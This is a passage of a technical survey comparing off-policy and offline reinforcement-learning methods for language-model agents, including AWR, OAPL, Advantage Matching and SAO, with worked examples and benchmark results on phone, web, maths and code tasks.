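Bai and colleagues suggest that AWR failed because it stays too close to the recorded behaviour. This agrees with the robot experiments of Park and colleagues, in which AWR often fell behind methods that could move further from the data. But the KL values don't fit this explanation well. A policy that had hardly changed would have a KL divergence from the data near zero, whereas AWR's was 87% of the best-of-16 policy's. AWR's success rate still fell slightly, while the best-of-16 policy's rose by 33 points.

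A simple calculation also suggests that AWR's policy had moved far enough to improve. An agent that always took the best of 16 samples from the old policy would have a KL divergence of at most

$$\ln 16-\frac{15}{16}\approx 1.84$$

per action, measured from the new policy to the old. The measured values may not be directly comparable, because Bai and colleagues report a divergence at the level of tokens. It may also include harmless changes, such as tapping a different part of the same button. Still, AWR seems to have changed the policy a good deal without making it better.

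A more specific explanation is that AWR can choose only among recorded actions. In this experiment it learned from one recorded action per screen, while the best-of-16 method could replace that action with a better one. If the recorded action was bad, AWR could only imitate it less. This limit accounts for much of the gap between the two methods, but it doesn't explain DigiRL's success, because offline DigiRL also learned from one recorded action per screen and reached 47.6%.

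#### Why DigiRL did better

One likely reason is that DigiRL's advantages include the actual outcome of the attempt, while those in the shared-critic experiment came from the critic's predictions. The MiRA ablations suggest that this difference can matter. When Wang and colleagues removed the actual outcomes and relied on the critic's one-step estimates, success dropped from about 31% to about 25% early in training, then recovered to about 37%, still below the full method's 43%. They attribute the drop to a critic that was still poorly calibrated.

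Errors in the critic may also harm AWR more than a method that compares several actions. Digi-Q estimates $Q$ and $V$ with separate networks and subtracts $V$ from $Q$ to get the advantage. Suppose that on one screen a good action has a $Q$ of 0.5, a bad one has 0.4, and $V$ should be 0.45. If the network puts $V$ at 0.35, both actions have positive advantages, and AWR reinforces whichever is in the log. The best-of-16 method still picks the good action, because it ranks actions by $Q$ and uses $V$ only to decide whether to learn from the screen.

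DigiRL also had its curriculum, and its developers designed the whole method around weighted imitation. The AWR run in the comparison used a critic and an amount of training chosen for Digi-Q, and the published settings don't include a value of $\beta$ for it. The result is therefore good evidence that AWR is a poor way to use this critic, but weaker evidence about AWR in general.

#### The opposite ranking in ArCHer

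The ArCHer experiments also included an offline comparison on Twenty Questions, in which AWR scored highest. The scores below are averages over 1,280 games. A score of −20 means the agent never guessed the word.

| Offline method | Score |
|---|---|
| Critic with AWR | −14.1 |
| Critic with REINFORCE and imitation | −15.3 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | −15.4 |
| Imitation of all data | −16.8 |
| Critic with REINFORCE | −20 |

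ArCHer and Digi-Q use the name REINFORCE for different procedures. In ArCHer, the policy wrote new replies and the critic scored them. As the policy changed, its replies became less like those in the data, so it could learn to produce replies that the critic overrated. In Digi-Q's comparison, REINFORCE used only the recorded actions, so the critic never scored an unfamiliar one.

The best-of-16 method falls between these two. Its candidates are new, but they come from a copy of the old agent, so most resemble actions in the data. The copy stays fixed during training, which keeps the policy from drifting toward the critic's mistakes but also means that one round of the method can't teach the agent an action the old agent would almost never try.

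In the ArCHer experiment, AWR's critic also used implicit Q-learning. When the critic instead used an ordinary average of the recorded actions' values, AWR scored −14.5, still better than filtered behaviour cloning. AWR's performance therefore seems to depend on the critic and the task, and neither paper tests enough combinations to separate their effects.

### Phone and computer agents in 2026

Developers now mostly train such agents online, in simulated applications that they can reset. For *CUA-Gym*, Wang and colleagues built 94 imitation web applications, because logins, rate limits and changing content make real websites impossible to reset reliably. A program can set each application's starting data and inspect the result, so training doesn't need a language model as a judge. On WebArena, which was not part of training, the smaller model's score rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger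 one's from 54.0% to 56.0%. These gains were smaller than those on the main test.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter phone agent in MobileGym, which imitates phone apps in a browser. The agent attempted each of 192 tasks eight times, and they compared its attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. Training on these 1,536 attempts, a number similar to DigiRL's, raised the agent's success rate from 38.7% to 51.6%. The tasks and models differ too much from DigiRL's to compare the scores.

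The same study shows that a program can also judge attempts poorly. When the program accepted only one predetermined way of completing each task, success reached only 41.1%. In one group of eight attempts, seven deleted an alarm correctly, but only one did so in the expected way. That attempt received an advantage of +2.48, while the other six successes received −0.35. The original reward would have given all seven an advantage of +0.35. Unlike a carelessly written program, DigiRL's Gemini judge could in principle accept any route to the goal.

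*OpenWebRL* (2026) reports successful online training of visual agents on live websites. Its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on three sets of live-web tasks after imitation and 68.7% after reinforcement learning, with 2,200 training tasks. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* describes fully online methods such as GRPO as hard to apply to live websites, because the sites change and each attempt is expensive. It tests GRPO only on WebShop.

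The Best-of-Q experiments of Biré and colleagues use Digi-Q's way of ranking actions after training. Keeping the model frozen avoids having to decide how to update the policy, but the agent has to generate and score several actions at every step.

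## Regression on stale data during online training

For DigiRL's shopping agent, new attempts mattered more than the learning rule. These attempts can come from an earlier version of the agent if the update can handle older data, but policy gradients can do so only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues, who developed the PACE filter, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and varied how many updates old the data could be. Early in training, the model learned more slowly as this limit rose, and it was slowest with a limit of eight updates.

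AWR can use older data because its target depends on the policy that produced the data, not the current policy. Several newer methods keep this target and collect new data periodically. Some also keep AWR's weighted imitation, while others replace it with a squared error, which can lower the probability of failed attempts.

### AWR with new answers at every step

The simplest combination is to run AWR on the model's newest answers, as He, Zhao and colleagues did in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025). At each step, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model or a language-model judge scores them. The average score serves as the baseline. A second KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, so each answer gets the weight

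$$w=\exp\!\left(\frac{A-\alpha\ln(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The penalty is $\alpha$ per unit of divergence from the starting model and $\beta$ per unit of divergence from the current policy. If $\alpha = \beta$, an answer that is four times as likely under the current policy as under the starting model loses half its weight.

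A GPT-4 judge preferred this method's summaries of Reddit posts to reference summaries 98.3% of the time, compared with 65.9% for PPO and 80.2% for RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares answers within a group. But imitating the best of several answers reached 98.1%, so the exponential weights added almost nothing on this task. They added more on a test of helpfulness, where the method scored 92.7% and imitation scored 88.3%. These experiments use new answers at every step and involve no long tasks, so they don't test how well the method works on stale data.

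### From weights to targets

OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy) changes the loss. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from the same ideal policy as AWR. Let $\mu$ be the generator's policy, $y$ a complete attempt at task $x$, and $r$ its reward. The ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-V^*(x)}{\beta}\right),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

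The optimal value $V^*$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by $\mu$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x)$$

The right-hand side is the *optimal advantage*. It tells the learner how far the log-probability of each attempt should move, so OAPL fits the model to it by least squares:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_x\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}-\big(r_i-\hat V^*(x)\big)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V^*(x)=\beta\ln\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{\,r_i/\beta}$$

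OAPL computes the estimate $\hat V^*$ from a group of $G$ attempts, so it needs no critic. The estimate approaches the group's average reward when $\beta$ is large and the group's best reward when $\beta$ is small.

In the earlier example, the agent tried four times to buy the red shirt and succeeded once. The table shows the factor by which the target multiplies each attempt's old probability.

| $\beta$ | Estimated value | Factor for the success | Factor for each failure |
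|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.301 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.477 | 2.85 | 0.385 |
| 0.1 | 0.861 | 4.00 | 0.0002 |

AWR's weights are the same numbers once we scale them to average 1. At $\beta=0.5$, they were 4.48 and 0.61, and dividing both by their average of 1.57 gives 2.85 and 0.385. AWR uses these numbers as weights for imitation, so it trains the model to imitate even the failures. OAPL uses them as targets. The update for each attempt is proportional to

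$$r-\hat V^*-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}$$

For a failure, the term that scales the update starts at −0.477 and shrinks to −0.130 when the failure's probability has halved. It reaches zero when the probability has fallen to 38.5% of its old value, and below that the update raises the probability again. OAPL can therefore learn directly from failures without the unlimited penalties that contributed to collapse in policy-gradient training.

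WebRL's loss has the same form as OAPL's, but WebRL uses a critic to estimate the advantage of each action, while OAPL compares whole attempts within a group.

The generator keeps producing attempts while the learner updates the policy. Every $L$ updates, the system copies the learner's weights to the generator and empties the data buffer, so $\mu$ and $\hat V^*$ always refer to a single policy. The target stays the same between copies, however far the learner has moved. The loss uses the probabilities the generator recorded, so it also accounts for the numerical mismatch between generator and learner.

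OAPL takes its loss from A\*PO, which *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduced. A\*PO trains on fresh data, needs only one new answer per prompt and estimates $V^*$ under a fixed reference policy. OAPL instead trains on older data from the generator and replaces the reference policy each time the trainer copies its weights to the generator.

### Two values of beta

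In practice, Ritter and colleagues use $\beta=1$ to estimate the value and $\beta=0.001$ in the squared error. If they used 0.001 for both, the model would learn almost entirely from its failures. With one success in four attempts, for example, the estimated value would be 0.999, giving the success an advantage of about +0.001 and each failure −0.999. Estimating the value with $\beta=1$ gives advantages of +0.64 and −0.36 instead.

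Dividing these by 0.001 gives target changes in log-probability of +643 and −357. These large changes apply to a whole answer, which in these experiments could run to 16,384 tokens in maths and 32,000 in code. Spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, they make each token about 7% more likely in a success and 4% less likely in a failure. In a successful attempt where the agent wrote only 200 tokens, each token would have to become about 25 times as likely, which is rarely possible. The right divisor therefore depends on the length of the attempts.

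A small $\beta$ also makes rounding errors less important. If rounding makes the generator's and trainer's log-probabilities differ by 0.02 per token, in random directions, the total difference over 10,000 tokens is typically about 2. This would shift the effective advantage by 1 with $\beta=0.5$, as much as the difference between success and failure, but by only 0.002 with $\beta=0.001$.

### Results on maths and code

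Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on maths problems, copying new weights to the generator every 50 updates. They compared it with GRPO, which used data at most one update old and importance ratios to correct for mismatch. OAPL did better on all three sets of competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. The model's entropy collapsed under GRPO but stayed high under OAPL, and OAPL training also remained stable with 100 updates between copies.

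These results average three runs per method, but the comparison may favour OAPL somewhat. The researchers tried four combinations of its two $\beta$ values and mention no similar search for GRPO. They also used a fairly plain version of GRPO, without the sequence-level clipping that helped in ARLArena.

In the code experiment, the goal was for OAPL to match DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a modified GRPO, using only two rounds of data. The starting model wrote eight programs for every problem, and the learner made one pass over the usable ones, which took about 400 updates. The new model then wrote programs for 4,000 of the problems, and the learner made four passes over those programs.

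The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, with about 200,000 generated programs instead of 650,000. Many of DeepCoder's programs had a shorter length limit, but even counting each of those as half a program, its total is about 580,000, nearly three times as many.

It is less certain that OAPL matches DeepCoder's score than that it uses less data. Ritter and colleagues couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. They also chose the best of four OAPL checkpoints by their scores on the same test. Still, the experiment shows that a language model can keep improving with data hundreds of updates old.

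### Search agents with up to 200 steps

In the maths and coding tasks, the model gives a single answer and gets no replies from an environment. *KARL* (2026) provides evidence from longer tasks, for which Databricks used OAPL to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search fixed collections of documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent looks for one person or thing that meets several conditions and can take up to 200 steps. On TREC-Biogen, it writes a report from biomedical abstracts in up to 50 steps.

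The model made eight attempts at each question, and a filter removed questions on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. OAPL then trained the model on the remaining questions, and the updated model collected the next batch. The main model went through two such rounds, with about 160,000 attempts in total. CUA-Gym's online runs used about two million attempts, though on different tasks.

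| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | TREC-Biogen | Average of four other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 66.0 | 51.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus only | 59.6 | 68.0 | 51.3 |
| TREC-Biogen only | 42.2 | 85.0 | 53.3 |
| Both | 58.5 | 80.2 | 53.7 |

OAPL clearly improved the agents on the tasks they practised but helped only slightly on the others. The gain on TREC-Biogen may be somewhat inflated because the test has only 65 questions and the developers used examples from it to generate the training questions, although they removed any paraphrases. The BrowseComp-Plus agent trained on material derived from separate questions.

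When an attempt's history got too long, the model had to summarise it. OAPL gave every summary, and every segment between summaries, the reward of the whole attempt. This credit assignment is as crude as GRPO's, yet the model learned to write much better summaries. On BrowseComp-Plus, the untrained model scored 44% with its own summaries and 54% with the trained model's. The trained model scored 46% with the untrained model's summaries and 57% with its own.

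Splitting an attempt into segments also departs from the derivation, which sets one target for the whole attempt. If each of five segments gets the full target, the attempt's total log-probability should change five times as much as intended.

*KARL* shows that OAPL works for long attempts, but not that it works better than GRPO, because it doesn't compare the two on these tasks. It does point to a practical benefit, since the developers could reuse the same recorded attempts for several training runs with different settings, whereas each GRPO run would need its own.

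Ritter and colleagues list four other methods that use a squared error on the log-ratio: REBEL, AGRO, REFUEL (for multi-turn conversations), and the method behind Kimi K2, an open model built for agent tasks. All four use rewards relative to the group instead of estimating $V^*$. K2 suggests that this kind of loss can work in a large production model, though we can't isolate the effect of the loss from a finished model's scores.

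### How the baseline changes the target

With squared regression on stale data, the choice of baseline changes the policy that the model is learning, whereas in an on-policy policy gradient it doesn't affect the average direction of the update. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) explains how the baseline has this effect.

Let $\rho$ be the factor by which training multiplies an attempt's old probability. The loss asks for $\rho=e^{A/\beta}$, but probabilities must add up to 1, so the factors must average 1 over all possible attempts. If the requested factors don't, the best compromise satisfies

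$$\ln\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

where the number $\tau$ brings the average back to 1. If the requested factors average more than 1, $\tau$ is positive and shrinks the largest factors most. Sakhi and colleagues call this *pessimistic*, because the policy commits less to the attempts that look best. If they average less than 1, $\tau$ is negative, the factors exceed the requested ones, and small errors in the advantage can have large effects.

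The table shows the result for three baselines at $\beta=0.5$, treating the four shopping attempts as the only possible ones.

| Baseline | Advantages (success, failure) | Factor for the success | Factor for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | +0.52, −0.48 | 2.85 | 0.385 |
| Average reward | +0.75, −0.25 | 2.41 | 0.53 |
| Average reward minus $\beta$ | +1.25, +0.25 | 1.78 | 0.74 |

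With the last baseline, even failures have a positive advantage, but they still become less likely because the probability of the success rises more and the probabilities can't sum to more than 1. AWR works the same way.

OAPL's estimated value makes the factors average exactly 1 within each group. But the estimate varies between groups, and Sakhi and colleagues prove that this variation lowers the overall average below 1, so OAPL's target is in the unstable range when it uses a single $\beta$. Using a much larger $\beta$ for the value moves the baseline closer to the average reward and makes the target pessimistic again. Sakhi and colleagues instead propose the average reward minus $\beta$ as the baseline, which guarantees a pessimistic target with only one $\beta$ to choose.

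They tested this on maths problems with Qwen3-8B and groups of four answers. With answers generated by weights up to 32 updates old, their version stayed stable at $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL lost entropy and accuracy at small values. OAPL also became unstable when the lag rose to 128 or 256 updates.

This doesn't contradict the OAPL results, because Sakhi and colleagues used the same $\beta$ in both places. With $\beta = 0.001$, that version learns almost only from failures, as in the earlier example, while their correction shifts the baseline by only 0.001. The comparison therefore mostly supports using a baseline near the average reward and gives little evidence about the extra shift. It also doesn't show whether their method beats OAPL with two well-chosen values.

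### Which updates preserve the optimum

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study updates that multiply each attempt's log-probability gradient by an importance weight and an advantage. They prove that if training starts from the best policy and uses old data, such an update can leave that policy unchanged in only two ways.

One correction is to weight each attempt by its exact importance ratio, but this is far too noisy for long attempts. The other is to include a KL penalty in the reward and use the optimal value as the baseline. In the four-attempt example, a penalty of 0.523 lowers the successful attempt's reward from 1 to 0.477. The failures have become less likely, so their penalty is negative and raises their reward from 0 to 0.477. Both rewards equal the baseline, so every attempt has an advantage of zero and the policy stops changing.

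AWR's scaled weights also satisfy the importance-ratio condition. The factor of 2.85 is the ratio of the success's probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. AWR avoids the usual noise because it calculates this ratio from the reward instead of multiplying thousands of token ratios.

Sakhi and colleagues recommend a baseline below the optimal value, which seems to conflict with this theorem. But Cao and colleagues also find a benefit in lowering the baseline. Lowering it by $\delta$ has the same effect as adding ordinary imitation of the recorded attempts with weight $\delta$, which keeps the policy close to the data. With this shift, their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, rather than every policy the learner might choose. The shift they analyse shrinks as the dataset grows, so a lower baseline makes most sense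 when data is scarce.

#### Random environments

The KL condition also assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always leads to the same result. This is true when a model writes a single answer, but not when a web page sometimes fails to load. The same attempt can then earn a reward of 1 on one day and 0 on another, and no single log-ratio can match both rewards.

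In the example of the results page with three shirts, the ideal policy at $\beta=0.5$ opened the third shirt 35% of the time. A squared-error method that estimates the optimal value from individual successes and failures, as OAPL does, has a target of 47%, even with unlimited data. Using the average reward as the baseline gives a target of 34%. For agents in unpredictable environments, this simpler baseline may therefore be better as well as more stable.

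### Advantage Matching

In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replace the optimal advantage with the current policy's advantage, including the KL penalty. They prove that $\beta$ times the log-ratio equals this advantage everywhere only when the policy is optimal. With fresh data, the gradient of their loss is the same as an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty.

The drawback is that the target now changes with the policy. Do and colleagues therefore bring back the importance ratio of the whole answer for stale data. This is manageable in their experiments because answers have at most 3,072 tokens and the generator gets new weights regularly. But the ratio usually shrinks as answers get longer, so it also gives short answers more weight. On a long agent task, the ratio would have the same problem as any product of thousands of ratios.

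The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Model | GRPO | Advantage Matching | With recorded solutions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.6% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.8% | 40.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.3% |

Advantage Matching beat GRPO by 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points in maths and by 0.9 to 1.6 on coding tests. Adding recorded solutions helped the maths model most, perhaps because its own solutions already resembled them.

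Do and colleagues also tested TBRM, another squared-error method. It scored 41.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but training collapsed with the other models at every setting they tried. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, TBRM has the same best policy as their KL-based update, so a loss with the right optimum can still be hard to train.

### Single-rollout training for GLM-5.2

Developers can also keep the policy gradient and limit the damage from stale data. Z.ai did this for GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, using Hou and colleagues' single-rollout asynchronous optimisation (SAO). With SAO, the model makes only one attempt at each task, so the learner can use each attempt as soon as it ends. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group while the others become stale.

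SAO also drops any token whose probability has changed too much since the generator produced it. It measures the change with the importance ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability recorded at generation, even if several versions of the model produced parts of the attempt. In the maths experiments, SAO kept only tokens with ratios between 0.7 and 6. Unlike ordinary clipping, this filter also removes failed actions that have become more than six times as likely.

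SAO has no group for comparison, so it needs an accurate critic. It trains the critic twice for every policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers, which had produced very large gradients. The advantage estimate skips the text that tools return and links the end of one action directly to the start of the next.

The next table compares methods on maths problems with a Python tool.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
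|---|---|---|
| GRPO, before it collapsed | 84.2% | 54.8% |
| GRPO with SAO's token filter | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| One attempt per task, recent average as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while SAO trained stably for about 1,000. Most of the gain came from the token filter, which also stabilised GRPO. Using one attempt per task helped further only with a good critic. Hou and colleagues found that values for each token worked better than values for whole turns (89.8% against 87.3% on AIME after 400 steps), whereas the Turn-PPO results favoured values for whole turns.

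Single attempts also suit tasks that can't be repeated, such as conversations with real users. In a simulated writing task, Hou and colleagues changed the preferred style twice during training. SAO adapted faster than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because that average still reflected the old preference.

SAO needs a critic, which is a second large network, and fairly recent data, but it can learn from one attempt at a time. OAPL needs no critic and tolerates much older data, but it needs several attempts at each task from the same version of the model. Neither set of experiments compares the two directly.
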